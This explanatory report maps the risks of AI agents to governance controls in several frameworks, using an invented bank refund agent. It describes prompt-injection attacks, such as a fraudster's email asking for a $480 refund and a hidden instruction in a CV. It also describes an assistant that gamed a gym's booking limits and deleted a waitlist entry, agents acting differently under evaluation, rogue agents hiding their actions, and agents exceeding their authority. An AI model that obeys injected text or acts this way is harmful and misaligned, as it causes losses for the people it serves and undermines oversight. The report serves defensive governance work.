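# Mapping the Risks of AI Agents to Governance Controls, and Testing Whether the Controls Operate

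## What are AI agents, risks and controls?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools to pursue a goal. Companies and public bodies use agents for tasks such as answering customers, writing software and handling purchasing. An organisation that deploys an agent has to work out what could go wrong and what to do about it. Many start from a governance framework, a document that lists risks and the measures, or controls, that should contain each one. Some frameworks also name the cloud services that can supply a control. Because a framework only describes what should exist, someone still has to test whether each control is switched on and works.

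An invented bank, for example, has a customer-service agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their accounts, issues refunds and writes replies. An employee must approve any refund above $500 before the money moves, and 12,000 refunds exceed that amount in the six months an audit covers. The agent makes 1,000,000 tool calls a month. A tool call is a single request to other software, such as a search of the account database.

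### How an agent works

The bank's developers give the model a written goal, to resolve the customer's complaint within the refund policy, and a list of tools for searching accounts, issuing refunds and sending replies. A customer emails to say she believes a shop charged her twice for a $60 purchase. The model reads the email and produces a short piece of structured text that names the search tool and specifies her recent transactions. The model has no direct access to the database, so ordinary software around it runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then chooses its next step. It might request a refund if there are two $60 charges, or write back to ask for a receipt if there is only one. The loop ends when the model produces a final reply or the software reaches a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds.

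*Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide from the AI developer Anthropic, describes agents in similar terms and distinguishes them from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of steps beforehand. A reviewer can list every route through a workflow by reading its code, but can't do this for an agent because the model chooses its steps as it runs. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the Australian government's cyber-security agency, similarly distinguishes agents from advice-giving chatbots. In its description, people set the goals, constraints and permissions, and the agent then carries out actions over time.

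### Why acting changes the risk

If the model misreads the refund policy, a chatbot that drafts text for staff produces a wrong sentence, which an employee may well catch, but the bank's agent makes a wrong payment. Amazon Web Services' *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* draws the same contrast. People review what a generative model writes and use it at their discretion, while an agent can complete an unintended action before anyone has time to step in. Errors also build on one another, because each step starts from the result of the last. If an agent got each step right 99% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would finish a ten-step task without error only about 90% of the time. Even rare faults add up at high volume. At 1,000,000 calls a month, a fault in one call in 10,000 would produce 100 faulty calls.

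In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) attributed the problem to the way the assistant carried out its own user's request, and linked it to specification gaming, in which an agent meets the letter of its objective in a way that conflicts with what its user intended.

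Agents also hold credentials. To search an account, the bank's agent must prove to the database that it has permission, using a secret key or token, which works like a password. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how carelessly organisations hand out these credentials. Some people give an agent their own login, which makes it hard to tell afterwards who did what. Others issue keys that stay valid for a long time and give access to far more than the task requires, then leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs, where anyone who finds them can use them.

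The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a hypothetical attack on a purchasing agent. An organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent and gains all of the agent's permissions, including the ability to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action is recorded under the trusted agent's name.

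The standard defence is least privilege, which NIST's glossary defines as restricting users, and the processes that act for them, to the minimum access their tasks require. The bank's agent needs to read transactions and issue refunds, so its credential should not let it change a customer's address or open a loan. This limits the damage the agent can do but doesn't eliminate it. NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent may come across a stray credential or a software flaw and use it to gain more access. The agent also needs the refund tool to do its work, so least privilege doesn't stop it from issuing refunds the bank doesn't owe.

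Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads that causes it to follow someone else's instructions. Security specialists call it indirect prompt injection when the attacker has no direct access to the system and plants the text in a document or an email. A job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve the candidate. At the bank, a fraudster could write in a complaint that a manager has already agreed to a $480 refund and that the agent should pay it now.

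*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to how language models work. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by passing the user's input to the database separately from the command, so that the database never executes the input. A language model doesn't allow this separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and the bank's instructions and the fraudster's email are both just text. Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions, mark outside material as data, or scan for suspicious content. These measures make an attack harder, but David C expects that none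 of them will permanently fix the weakness, and is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword the attack.

David C therefore puts more weight on limiting what a deceived model could do. He cites a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's own. The rule is a good one, but the bank can't follow it because every email its agent reads comes from an outsider, and no outsider may issue refunds from the bank's funds. Strict application would take away the tool that makes the agent useful. The bank can cap what the tool will pay, or accept some exposure. David C adds that a system which cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk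 and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that reads account records and pays out money is hard to fit into that description.

Even with honest customers and a sound policy, the agent may handle the same email differently each time. FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (2026), which members of the Fintech Open Source Foundation wrote for financial firms, explains why. At each step, a model computes a probability for every possible next token and draws from that distribution, so the same input can yield different output. Developers can reduce the randomness, but small numerical differences between runs on the hardware can still affect the result. The model's supplier may also update it without notice. In a chatbot, these variations mostly change the wording, but an agent that makes a different choice at the first step can call a different tool, receive different information, and then take entirely different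 actions.

This makes testing awkward, because a passed test shows only that the agent handled that email properly on that occasion. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors add that agents may behave differently during an evaluation.

### Risks, controls and what remains

A risk is a harm that might happen, weighed by how likely it is and how bad it would be. Stating a risk's cause, event and loss helps a bank look for a measure that interrupts it. For example, "an outsider's email causes the agent to pay a refund that the bank does not owe" includes all three. "Prompt injection" names only a technique, and a bank can do little with the phrase by itself.

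Such a measure is called a control. A control can be technical or organisational, and it is meant to prevent, detect or correct a specified harm. A control catalogue is a published list of numbered controls. The numbers let a bank, its auditor and its regulator be sure they are discussing the same item. Publishers also number risks, and the variability just described is risk RI-06 in the FINOS framework.

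Auditors use "control" in this sense, which covers both a locked cash drawer and a software filter. The research field called AI control uses the word more narrowly, for methods of keeping a model from doing harm even if it is deliberately working against the people who oversee it.

No control removes a risk completely, and the risk that remains is called residual risk. NIST's glossary entry *residual risk* gives several definitions, one of which is the risk that remains after an organisation has both documented its responses and performed them. Suppose 100 fraudulent emails a month would fool the bank's agent without any controls, and a filter stops 90 of them. The residual risk is the ten that get through. If someone has switched the filter off, the residual risk is all 100, even if the bank has documented the filter.

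### Kinds of control

Auditors sort controls by when they act, usually into the three types described in the New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller's *Strengthening New Jersey Agencies* (2026). Preventive controls reduce the chance that a problem occurs. The bank's approval rule is preventive because an employee looks at a large refund before the money leaves. Detective controls find problems that have already occurred. The bank might compare each day's payments with the refunds its staff approved and report any that don't match. Once someone has found a problem, corrective controls address it and its cause. For example, the bank recovers a wrong payment, then changes the permission or instruction that allowed it.

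These labels depend on which harm is meant. The employee who turns down a $900 refund has prevented a bad payment and also detected a bad request. The bank needs to settle whether any control acts before the harm becomes permanent. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) rulebook for federal agencies, tells managers to prioritize preventive controls. This advice suits agents particularly well because they act fast and may be able to undo little of what they do.

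However, both NIST and AWS warn that people who are asked for too many approvals start to give them by reflex. The bank's 12,000 large refunds come to about 66 a day, which a team could plausibly read with care. Over the same six months, the agent makes 6,000,000 tool calls, or 500 for every approval. If the bank required a person to approve every call, its staff would face about 23 a minute, day and night, and their approval would mean very little. AWS therefore recommends keeping human decisions for actions with serious consequences, such as financial transactions.

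Controls can also be divided into technical and organisational ones. A technical control works through software or equipment. For example, the bank's payment system rejects any refund above $500 that lacks a recorded approval. An organisational control works through people and rules, such as a written policy naming the employees who may approve refunds and the manager who answers for the agent. The approval rule needs both, because without the software the agent could pay before anyone knew to object, and without the policy the recorded approval might come from someone with no authority to give it.

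AWS argues that technical controls for agents should begin with fixed rules outside the model. A cleverly written email may persuade a model to ignore its instructions, but it can't change the payment system's code. The argument is sound, but fixed rules can leave gaps. The fraudster who asked for $480 avoids the approval rule because the request is below the limit. The bank may therefore have no control against large numbers of small unjustified refunds, even though it has one against large refunds.

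Staff and managers run controls as part of their ordinary work. The New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller stresses that internal auditors stand apart from that work so that they can judge whether controls exist where they are needed, are adequately designed and operate effectively. An auditor at the bank will find a list of risks that includes the approval rule, 12,000 refunds to which the rule applied, and an agent that may treat the same email differently tomorrow. For each risk on the list, the auditor needs to ask which control addresses it, whether that control is in place and whether it works.

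## Which risks and controls do the frameworks list?

The bank can draw on existing catalogues to list its risks. Since mid-2025, industry groups and governments have published at least six that are relevant to AI agents, and NIST is preparing another set. Among those with numbered entries, the shortest has ten and the longest has 247. The publishers count different things, so the number of entries is a poor guide to how thorough a catalogue is.

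The two longest catalogues list control objectives. A control objective states what result an organisation should achieve, but not how. For example, "No refund above $500 leaves the bank without an authorised employee's approval" is an objective. A block on unapproved refunds in the payment system and a written policy naming the authorised employees are both controls that serve it. Other catalogues list risks, and a single risk may require a dozen controls.

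### Catalogues written for agents

OWASP is a non-profit foundation best known for its lists of the most serious security flaws in web software. OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025 with help from more than 100 contributors. The document lists ten risks, coded ASI01 to ASI10, and is for people who build agents, defend them or decide whether to use them.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten risks. In agent goal hijack (ASI01), hidden text redirects an agent to an attacker's purpose, as the fraudster's email to the bank would. Tool misuse (ASI02) is the destructive use of a legitimate tool. Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) includes agents using leaked credentials to act far beyond their intended scope. The next three risks are compromised outside components (ASI04), unintended code execution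 (ASI05) and false material in an agent's memory that changes its behaviour long afterwards (ASI06). Forged messages between agents (ASI07) and errors that cascade through automated systems (ASI08) matter mainly where several agents work together. In human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09), a confident explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful. Rogue agents (ASI10) conceal what they do or act on purposes of their own.

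ASI09 applies directly to the bank's approval rule. An employee who reads the agent's summary of a complaint before deciding on a $900 refund may approve the refund because the summary is fluent, even though it is wrong. Sotiropoulos and colleagues present all ten risks as lessons from experience but name an incident for only six. ASI09 is not one of the six, so the bank has no case to study for the risk most relevant to its main control.

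The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry. People often call it the Five Eyes guidance, after the intelligence alliance to which the five countries belong. It sorts risks into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs, or when an attacker steals its identity.
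- Design and configuration risks come from choices that people make before the agent starts work, such as connecting a component nobody has checked.
- Behaviour risks include an agent that finds a harmful shortcut to its goal, misleads its operators or obeys an attacker.
- Structural risks come from the connections among agents, tools and outside suppliers.
- Accountability risks make it hard to establish afterwards what caused an action and who answers for it.

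One scenario listed under design and configuration resembles the bank's situation. An organisation has an agent that sorts customer-support tickets and looks up accounts, and adds another company's scheduling component without reviewing the component's privileges. The agent checks permissions only once, at start-up, and then relies on the stored result. An attacker who takes over the component can therefore call sensitive account functions and then move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

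The guidance lists its remedies as bullet points under four stages: designing, developing, deploying and operating an agent. Each stage opens with a note on which readers need it most. Some remedies are precise enough to test, such as giving agents no write access to logs and having system designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide when an action needs human approval. An auditor would struggle to pass or fail others, such as the advice to build AI literacy. The remedies are not numbered, so a bank citing one in its records has to quote the heading and the wording.

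Singapore's framework gives more guidance on deciding which jobs an agent should do at all. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a notice from the country's digital ministry, dates the launch to 22 January 2026. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wrote the framework, then collected comments from more than 60 companies. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reached version 1.5 on 20 May and was updated again on 5 June. It is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them.

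IMDA names five types of risk: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. All five are outcomes, whereas most of OWASP's entries describe how things go wrong. A hijacked goal, for example, could lead to any of IMDA's five outcomes. The bank could therefore combine the two lists, taking the cause, "an outsider's email redirects the agent", from OWASP and the outcome, "the agent pays money without authority", from IMDA.

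IMDA's recommendations fall under four headings: assess and limit the risks at the start, make people accountable, put technical controls in place, and equip users to act responsibly. An organisation assesses a proposed use by weighing factors such as whether the agent can change data or only read it, whether anyone can reverse its actions, and whether it takes in material from outside. The refund agent is risky on all three counts because it moves money, a refund is hard to recover once the customer has spent it, and every complaint comes from an outsider.

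The framework includes a case study from Dayos, a company whose agent handles its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves 60% of requests without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The bank's $500 threshold sorts requests in the same way, but more crudely.

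Dayos put password resets and access requests in its lowest tier because it regards them as mild and fully reversible. That is debatable, because staff can reverse a password reset in a minute but may be unable to reverse what an intruder did with the account in the meantime. Dayos has a reviewer audit a sample of these tickets, which might catch the intrusion, but only after it happened. Two careful organisations could apply IMDA's factors to the same task and reach different answers.

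### Catalogues that extend older frameworks

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, built its AI Controls Matrix on an earlier matrix for cloud services. *AI Controls Matrix v1* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025) contained 243 control objectives in 18 subject areas, or domains. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) gives the current total as 247, still in 18 domains. Each control has a code that combines its domain with a number. For example, AIS-15 is an application-security control that concerns prompt injection.

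The model security domain has 13 controls for risks such as poisoned models and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) reported that version 1.1 added this domain, but Bregkou, who works for the Alliance, dates it to version 1.0. Version 1.1 is a modest revision, and an organisation that worked from version 1.0 has little to redo.

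Much of the matrix would apply to any company that uses the cloud. Bregkou counts 97 objectives, on subjects such as physical security, staffing and business continuity, that AIUC-1, a certification scheme for agents, leaves to other standards. The bank probably meets many of these already. The spreadsheet also records who owns each control, which is more useful to a firm that rents its model. The Alliance distinguishes five roles: model provider, cloud provider, application provider, provider of orchestration services (which connect models to tools and to one another) and customer. The bank can't guard the weights of a model that sits on a supplier's computers, but it can find out who is responsible for guarding them and ask for evidence.

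The Alliance also plans an annex on catastrophic risks, which will cover loss of human oversight and uncontrolled system behaviour, according to Security MEA's *CSAI Foundation Advances Efforts to Secure the Agentic Control Plane*. THE Journal's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Agentic AI Governance Work* (2026) reports that the Alliance plans to develop ways to validate the controls in late 2026, run pilot assessments in the first half of 2027 and finish in December 2027. The May announcement did not include the text of the controls.

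American banks have their own catalogue, the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which adapts a general framework from NIST, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*. More than 100 financial institutions took part in the work, and the Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of such institutions, publishes the result. The law firm ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) dates the release to 19 February 2026 and describes the framework as non-binding, but the firm expects it to become a reference point in examinations, internal audits and contract negotiations.

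*Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), by KPMG consultants who contributed to the framework and sell services around it, describes the framework's structure. NIST's original framework has four functions, which are govern, map, measure and manage. The institute kept them and added 230 control objectives, with 81 for govern, 47 for map, 59 for measure and 43 for manage. The code GV-1.1.1 refers to the first objective in sub-category 1.1 of the govern function. This objective is for an organisation to identify the laws, contracts and sector rules that apply to its AI, monitor them and build them into its policies and operations. An auditor would have to split it into several checks.

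A companion guide gives five example controls and four examples of evidence for each objective, for a total of 1,150 controls and 920 examples of evidence. KPMG stresses that these are illustrations and that the framework is not an exhaustive catalogue of AI risks or controls.

The number of objectives that apply depends on how far an organisation has gone with AI. A questionnaire places it in one of four stages. Only 21 objectives apply at the initial stage, and all 230 apply at the final one, "embedded". The invented bank fits only part of the final stage's description. Its agent makes decisions by itself with sensitive data, but the description also includes AI that runs throughout the organisation, and the bank has just one agent, in customer service. Because the questionnaire classifies the organisation as a whole, a newcomer to AI could deploy a single powerful agent and still be placed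 in a stage with fewer objectives. A cautious bank would therefore choose its stage based on its riskiest system.

FINOS writes for the same industry but lists risks and mitigations, with codes that begin RI and MI. *AI Governance Framework v1 Released* (Eberhardt, 2025) announced 34 entries in June 2025. For version 2.0, FINOS added six pairs of risks and mitigations specific to agents, bringing the total to 46. Version 3 followed on 26 October 2026. The risks fall into operational, security and regulatory groups, but the codes don't show a risk's group or rank. For example, RI-02 is a security risk, while RI-04 and RI-28 are operational.

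The FINOS entries are longer than most and use examples from finance. RI-28, on violations of trust boundaries between agents, describes a compromised customer-service agent that passes false customer information to a risk-assessment agent, which then makes bad credit decisions. RI-05 covers suppliers' unannounced model updates, which could make the bank's March test results outdated by April.

### NIST's general catalogue and its overlays

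SP 800-53 is NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls, which US federal agencies must use for their own information systems. Each control's code combines an abbreviation for its family with a number. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, which matches the catalogue's controls to an earlier version of the Alliance's matrix, lists AC-02 for account management and AC-03 for access enforcement. Both belong to the access-control family, and neither is specific to AI.

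An overlay adapts a general catalogue to one kind of system. It selects the relevant controls, explains how to apply them and may add or drop requirements. AC-03, for instance, requires a system to enforce the organisation's approved access rules. An overlay for agents could require the bank's systems to check the refund agent's permission at every tool call, whereas they might check an ordinary program's permission only once, at log-in. The control would still be AC-03, so an agency with years of records under that number could keep adding to them.

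NIST has not yet published an SP 800-53 overlay for AI agents. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned overlays, for generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and AI developers. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay in January 2026. Those were still the only two documents on the project page when NIST last updated it on 20 October 2026. An organisation that relies on SP 800-53 must therefore work out how the controls apply to an agent.

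The October update also renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). The name changed because of an executive order of 29 September 2026, which instructs US executive departments to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Documents that NIST had already issued keep their old titles. The new term does not imply greater ability, and applies equally to a small model that predicts loan defaults. It also makes the SP 800-53 catalogue harder to search, because SI was already the code for the catalogue's system and information integrity controls.

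### The catalogues side by side

| Catalogue and publisher | Status | What it lists | Numbering | Treatment of agents | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Governance Framework, FINOS | Version 3, October 2026; voluntary | Risks and mitigations | RI-28 for a risk; MI codes for mitigations | Six pairs of entries added in version 2.0 | Financial firms |
| AI Controls Matrix, Cloud Security Alliance | Version 1.1, 2026; voluntary | 247 control objectives in 18 domains | AIS-15 | Part of a matrix for all cloud-based AI; annex on loss of oversight planned | AI and cloud providers, and their customers |
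| Top 10 for Agentic Applications, OWASP | December 2025; voluntary | Ten risks, with mitigations | ASI01 to ASI10 | Whole list | Builders, defenders and decision-makers |
| Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, IMDA | Version 1.5, May 2026, updated in June; guidance | Five types of risk; advice under four headings | Section numbers; no codes for the risk types | Whole document | Organisations that deploy agents |
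| Careful adoption of agentic AI services, Australian Signals Directorate and partners | May 2026; guidance | Five categories of risk; recommended practices | None | Whole document | Developers, vendors and operators |
| Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, Cyber Risk Institute | February 2026; non-binding | 230 control objectives | GV-1.1.1 | Final adoption stage includes autonomous decisions | Financial institutions and their suppliers |
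| Overlays for SP 800-53, NIST | In preparation; no agent draft by October 2026 | Adaptations of existing controls | Codes of the parent catalogue, such as AC-03 | Two of five planned overlays | Organisations that use SP 800-53 |

These documents change quickly. The FINOS framework went through three major versions in 16 months, and IMDA revised its framework within four months of launching it. A bank that records "AI Controls Matrix, 243 objectives" has used version 1.0, but its auditor may be using version 1.1, which has four more. Any record that cites a code should also give the version.

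### Where they agree and where they differ

The frameworks agree most clearly on the risk of excessive access. OWASP lists it as ASI03, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners put privilege first among their five categories. IMDA advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and permissions at the planning stage. Under RI-28, FINOS describes agents that acquire privileges from other agents they interact with. The Alliance's matrix has a family of identity and access controls, with codes that begin with IAM. The frameworks also recommend much the same remedy, which is least privilege. The Five Eyes guidance adds details such as credentials that expire when a job is complete and fresh proof of identity before every privileged request.

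The catalogues also treat prompt injection as a risk, but they file it in different places. OWASP lists it first, as goal hijack. The Five Eyes guidance classes it mainly as a behaviour risk, and IMDA discusses it as a weakness of tools. FINOS mentions it in RI-14 as one of several reasons that systems stray from their business purpose. If the bank merged the lists by their headings alone, it could easily record the fraudster's email as four risks with four owners, each assuming that another had bought the filter.

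OWASP's ASI08, FINOS's RI-28, IMDA's discussion of compounding effects and the Five Eyes guidance on structural risks all cover failures that spread from one agent to the next. FINOS concentrates on an agent that an attacker has compromised. The Five Eyes scenario instead begins with an ordinary flaw: agents keep replanning and handing vague tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false output that others accept as true. An attacker's tool enters only at that point, so a bank that guarded only against intruders would miss the earlier failures.

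Unfair treatment is less prominent in the security catalogues than in the others. It is one of IMDA's five types of risk, and FINOS covers it in RI-16, which includes the example of a customer-service system that gives worse help to people who write in non-standard English. The US financial framework links each of its objectives to a principle of trustworthy AI, and fairness is one of those principles. Of the security documents, OWASP doesn't include it in its ten headings, and the Five Eyes guidance mentions bias only in passing. But the refund agent could turn down badly spelled complaints more often than polished ones without being attacked. If the bank's security team chose the catalogue alone, it could follow the whole document without ever checking for this.

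IMDA lists collusion as a risk, which has no counterpart among OWASP's headings or the Five Eyes categories. For example, pricing agents at competing companies might watch one another's prices and settle on higher ones without being told to cooperate. IMDA notes that researchers have studied this in simpler pricing algorithms and are now studying it in agents that use language models. The Five Eyes guidance discusses coordinated misbehaviour that a compromised agent starts. Collusion in IMDA's sense can happen without an attacker or a fault in any one agent, so a company that tested its own agent in isolation would probably find nothing wrong.

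The same part of IMDA's framework describes a conflict that the bank could face sooner. A customer-support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a second agent, assigned to protect revenue, blocks refunds above a threshold. Both do their jobs properly, but the bank breaks its promise to the customer. Neither agent has exceeded its authority, so access limits would not help, and someone has to decide which goal takes priority.

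### What a catalogue is good for

The Treasury released its framework with a glossary of AI terms, arguing that inconsistent vocabulary had made oversight harder. At the bank, for example, the fraud team calls the $480 email social engineering, the developers call it prompt injection, and a supplier's contract might not mention it at all. If the contract cites the code ASI01, the bank and the supplier can at least look up the same description when they argue about who should have stopped the attack.

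Catalogues also provide a baseline. A small credit union with no AI specialist can start from the 21 objectives for the initial stage rather than from scratch. But managers may mistake the baseline for everything they need to do. The refund agent is vulnerable to many small claims below $500 because of the bank's own threshold, so a general catalogue could not list this weakness.

The argument that a shared catalogue prevents duplicated work is harder to assess. A catalogue spares thousands of banks most of the work of running the same workshops on agent risks, but the publishers have duplicated one another's work. EFR, a European association of banks and insurers, held workshops from late 2025 to early 2026 and produced its own library of agent security risks, with control objectives and example controls. FINOS and the Cyber Risk Institute were serving much the same readers at about the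 same time. Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* reports that the partnership behind the US framework plans six publications, including the framework and the glossary. An international bank that no longer has to write its own list may still use a good part of the effort it saved to reconcile several published ones.

Critics often complain that older frameworks barely mention agents. In *AI and Open Source in Financial Services*, Carter and Ellison (2026) call traditional risk frameworks "structurally unequipped" for the speed at which firms are deploying agents. Ellison works for FINOS, which publishes a newer catalogue, so she has some interest in that conclusion. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners make a narrower criticism of OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The agencies argue that both concentrate on weaknesses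 of the model and may miss attacks that only an agent makes possible.

This criticism of OWASP was already out of date when it appeared, because OWASP's list for agents had been out for almost five months. The agencies include that list in their further reading. Akamai reports that the 2026 edition of the language-model list also covers agents more. The criticism is stronger against SP 800-53 while the agent overlays are still only planned.

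A control can apply to an agent without mentioning agents. The Five Eyes guidance advises organisations to handle AI within their existing security frameworks, because AI systems are still IT systems. IMDA likewise describes most agent risks as familiar risks in new places. AC-03 applies to the refund agent as it does to a clerk, and a bank that enforced it properly would already have prevented a good deal of harm.

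Older controls fit less well where they rest on assumptions about people, and the agencies concede that rules for human staff do not always carry over to agents. For example, banks have long separated duties by requiring one employee to request a payment and another to approve it, on the assumption that a story that fools one may not fool the other. The Five Eyes guidance extends this idea by recommending that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. If those agents run on the same model and read the same email, a fraudster may need only one story to fool them all, even though the bank's records would show separate identities and approvals, as the control requires.

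## How is a risk linked to a control?

To link a control to a risk, a team has to explain how the control would interrupt the harm. The team describes the system and works out how it could cause harm. It then chooses controls for each kind of harm, writes down the reason for each choice, and judges the risk that remains.

### The ARC Framework

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) sets out this procedure, the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework, in detail. The Responsible AI team at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, developed it, according to the project's website (GovTech Singapore, *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*). ARC is for central governance teams that have to check agents from many developers and can't study each one in depth. IMDA's national framework refers readers to ARC for sample controls (Apolitical,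 *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*).

The team first describes the agent's components, design and capabilities. The components are the model, instructions, tools and memory. The design covers how agents connect to one another, what each may access and how people monitor them. The capabilities are the kinds of action the agent can take by itself. ARC lists 13 of these, including business transactions, code execution and internet search. Khoo and colleagues prefer capabilities to a list of tools because many products do the same job, such as searching the web, and one product can do many jobs. Controls written for each product would soon be out of date.

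The refund agent has at least four of the 13 capabilities. It pays refunds (business transactions), sends customers replies that no employee has read (official communication), searches account records (file and data management) and chooses among its tools (tool use).

Each risk combines one of these elements with a way of failing and a resulting harm. In ARC, either the agent fails, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. The refund agent might misread the policy, which is an agent failure, or obey the fraudster's email, which is manipulation. A malfunctioning payment tool might report an error after it has paid, so the agent pays again. The bank loses money in all three cases, but it needs a different control for each cause.

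Some combinations make no sense, and Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that research or real cases support. This keeps the list short but could exclude weaknesses specific to one organisation, such as those that the bank's $500 threshold creates.

The draft register contains 46 risks. It has separate entries for prompt injection through websites, computer screens, and files or data, but none for email. The bank would probably put the fraudster's message under files or data, RISK-044, and rewrite the entry to describe what could actually happen. RISK-032, unauthorised execution of business transactions, doesn't cover the fraudster's $480 refund, because it applies to payments outside approval thresholds, roles or limits, and the refund is within all of them.

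The team then scores each risk from one to five for impact and for likelihood, and keeps only the risks that reach the minimum it sets for each score. In one worked example, 38 risks apply to a research assistant that searches the web and writes reports. The company sets the minimums at three for impact and four for likelihood, which leaves ten risks and 17 controls. In another example, 48 risks apply to an agent that builds web apps for people who can't program. That company sets both minimums at three, which leaves 25 risks.

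This filter can remove risks that deserve attention. At the first company, a catastrophic risk with a likelihood of three would drop off the list, because a high impact can't make up for a middling likelihood. The scores can also depend on controls that the filter then drops. Khoo and colleagues give the risk of a compromised model a likelihood of one because the research assistant uses models from trusted providers. But using trusted providers is a control, CTRL-0001, and once the risk is off the list, nothing on the list justifies keeping that control. CTRL-0001 is mandatory in ARC, so a careful team would keep it anyway, but an optional control could be dropped this way. The bank can avoid this second problem by first scoring each risk as though no controls were in place.

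ARC's controls have three levels. Level 0 is mandatory, organisations should adopt or adapt level 1, and level 2 is for high-risk systems. CTRL-0056, at level 1, requires explicit confirmation from the user before any business transaction. The refund agent's user is the customer, so a bank that followed the wording literally would ask a fraudulent customer to confirm their own refund. CTRL-0058 suits the bank better because it lets the agent propose a transaction but leaves the payment to a separate controller.

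The written reason for a link shows what the link depends on. *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, an online edition of ARC by the company LatticeFlow AI, gives a reason for each control. For human approval, it explains that the approver must see what the agent will do, why, and what could follow, and that the agent must be unable to bypass the approval. The bank might write, "The payment system holds any refund above $500 until an authorised employee approves it, and the agent cannot change this setting." If a developer later gives the agent access to the payment settings, anyone who reads that sentence can see that the link no longer holds, which a pair of codes in a spreadsheet would not show.

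Finally, the team judges the residual risk. Khoo and colleagues point to weaknesses in the controls, such as a filter trained on past attacks that misses a new one, and to risks that arise when an agent combines capabilities. An agent that can only read accounts or only send email is fairly harmless, but one that can do both could email someone's bank details to a stranger. If the remaining risk is too high, the team adds controls or changes the system. Khoo and colleagues say they have not yet evaluated ARC empirically, so there is no evidence yet that teams using it have fewer incidents.

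### From a FINOS risk to outside standards

FINOS's *Agent Action Authorization Bypass* (RI-24) is the risk that an agent acts beyond its authority. An agent might find a payment function that nobody meant it to use, or skip an approval step. It might combine permitted calls to reach a result that no single call should allow. It might also interpret its own permissions more broadly as it works. In one scenario, a customer-inquiry agent gains access to payment functions and starts making transfers because it misread a request or followed injected text.

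The corresponding mitigation is MI-18, FINOS's *Agent Authority Least Privilege Framework*. It applies least privilege through a tool manager, software that turns an agent's requests into tool calls and checks the agent's identity and role each time. The firm also builds business rules such as approval limits into the agent's permissions. FINOS calls a policy that exists only in the agent's prompt "guidance, not enforcement".

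MI-18 works well when an agent finds and calls a function it should not have, because the tool manager blocks the call. It is less effective against combinations of permitted calls. Suppose the agent believes that a customer deserves $900 and pays her $450 twice. Each payment is within the agent's permissions and below the approval limit, so a check on each call would allow both, and the bank also needs a rule about the total paid to a customer.

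MI-18's sample roles also pose a difficulty. FINOS's example of a customer-service agent can read account information but cannot modify anything or transfer money, so a refund agent that makes payments would exceed that role. The bank may depart from the example, but MI-18 calls for a documented business reason for each permission, and the bank would need a good one for letting the agent make payments.

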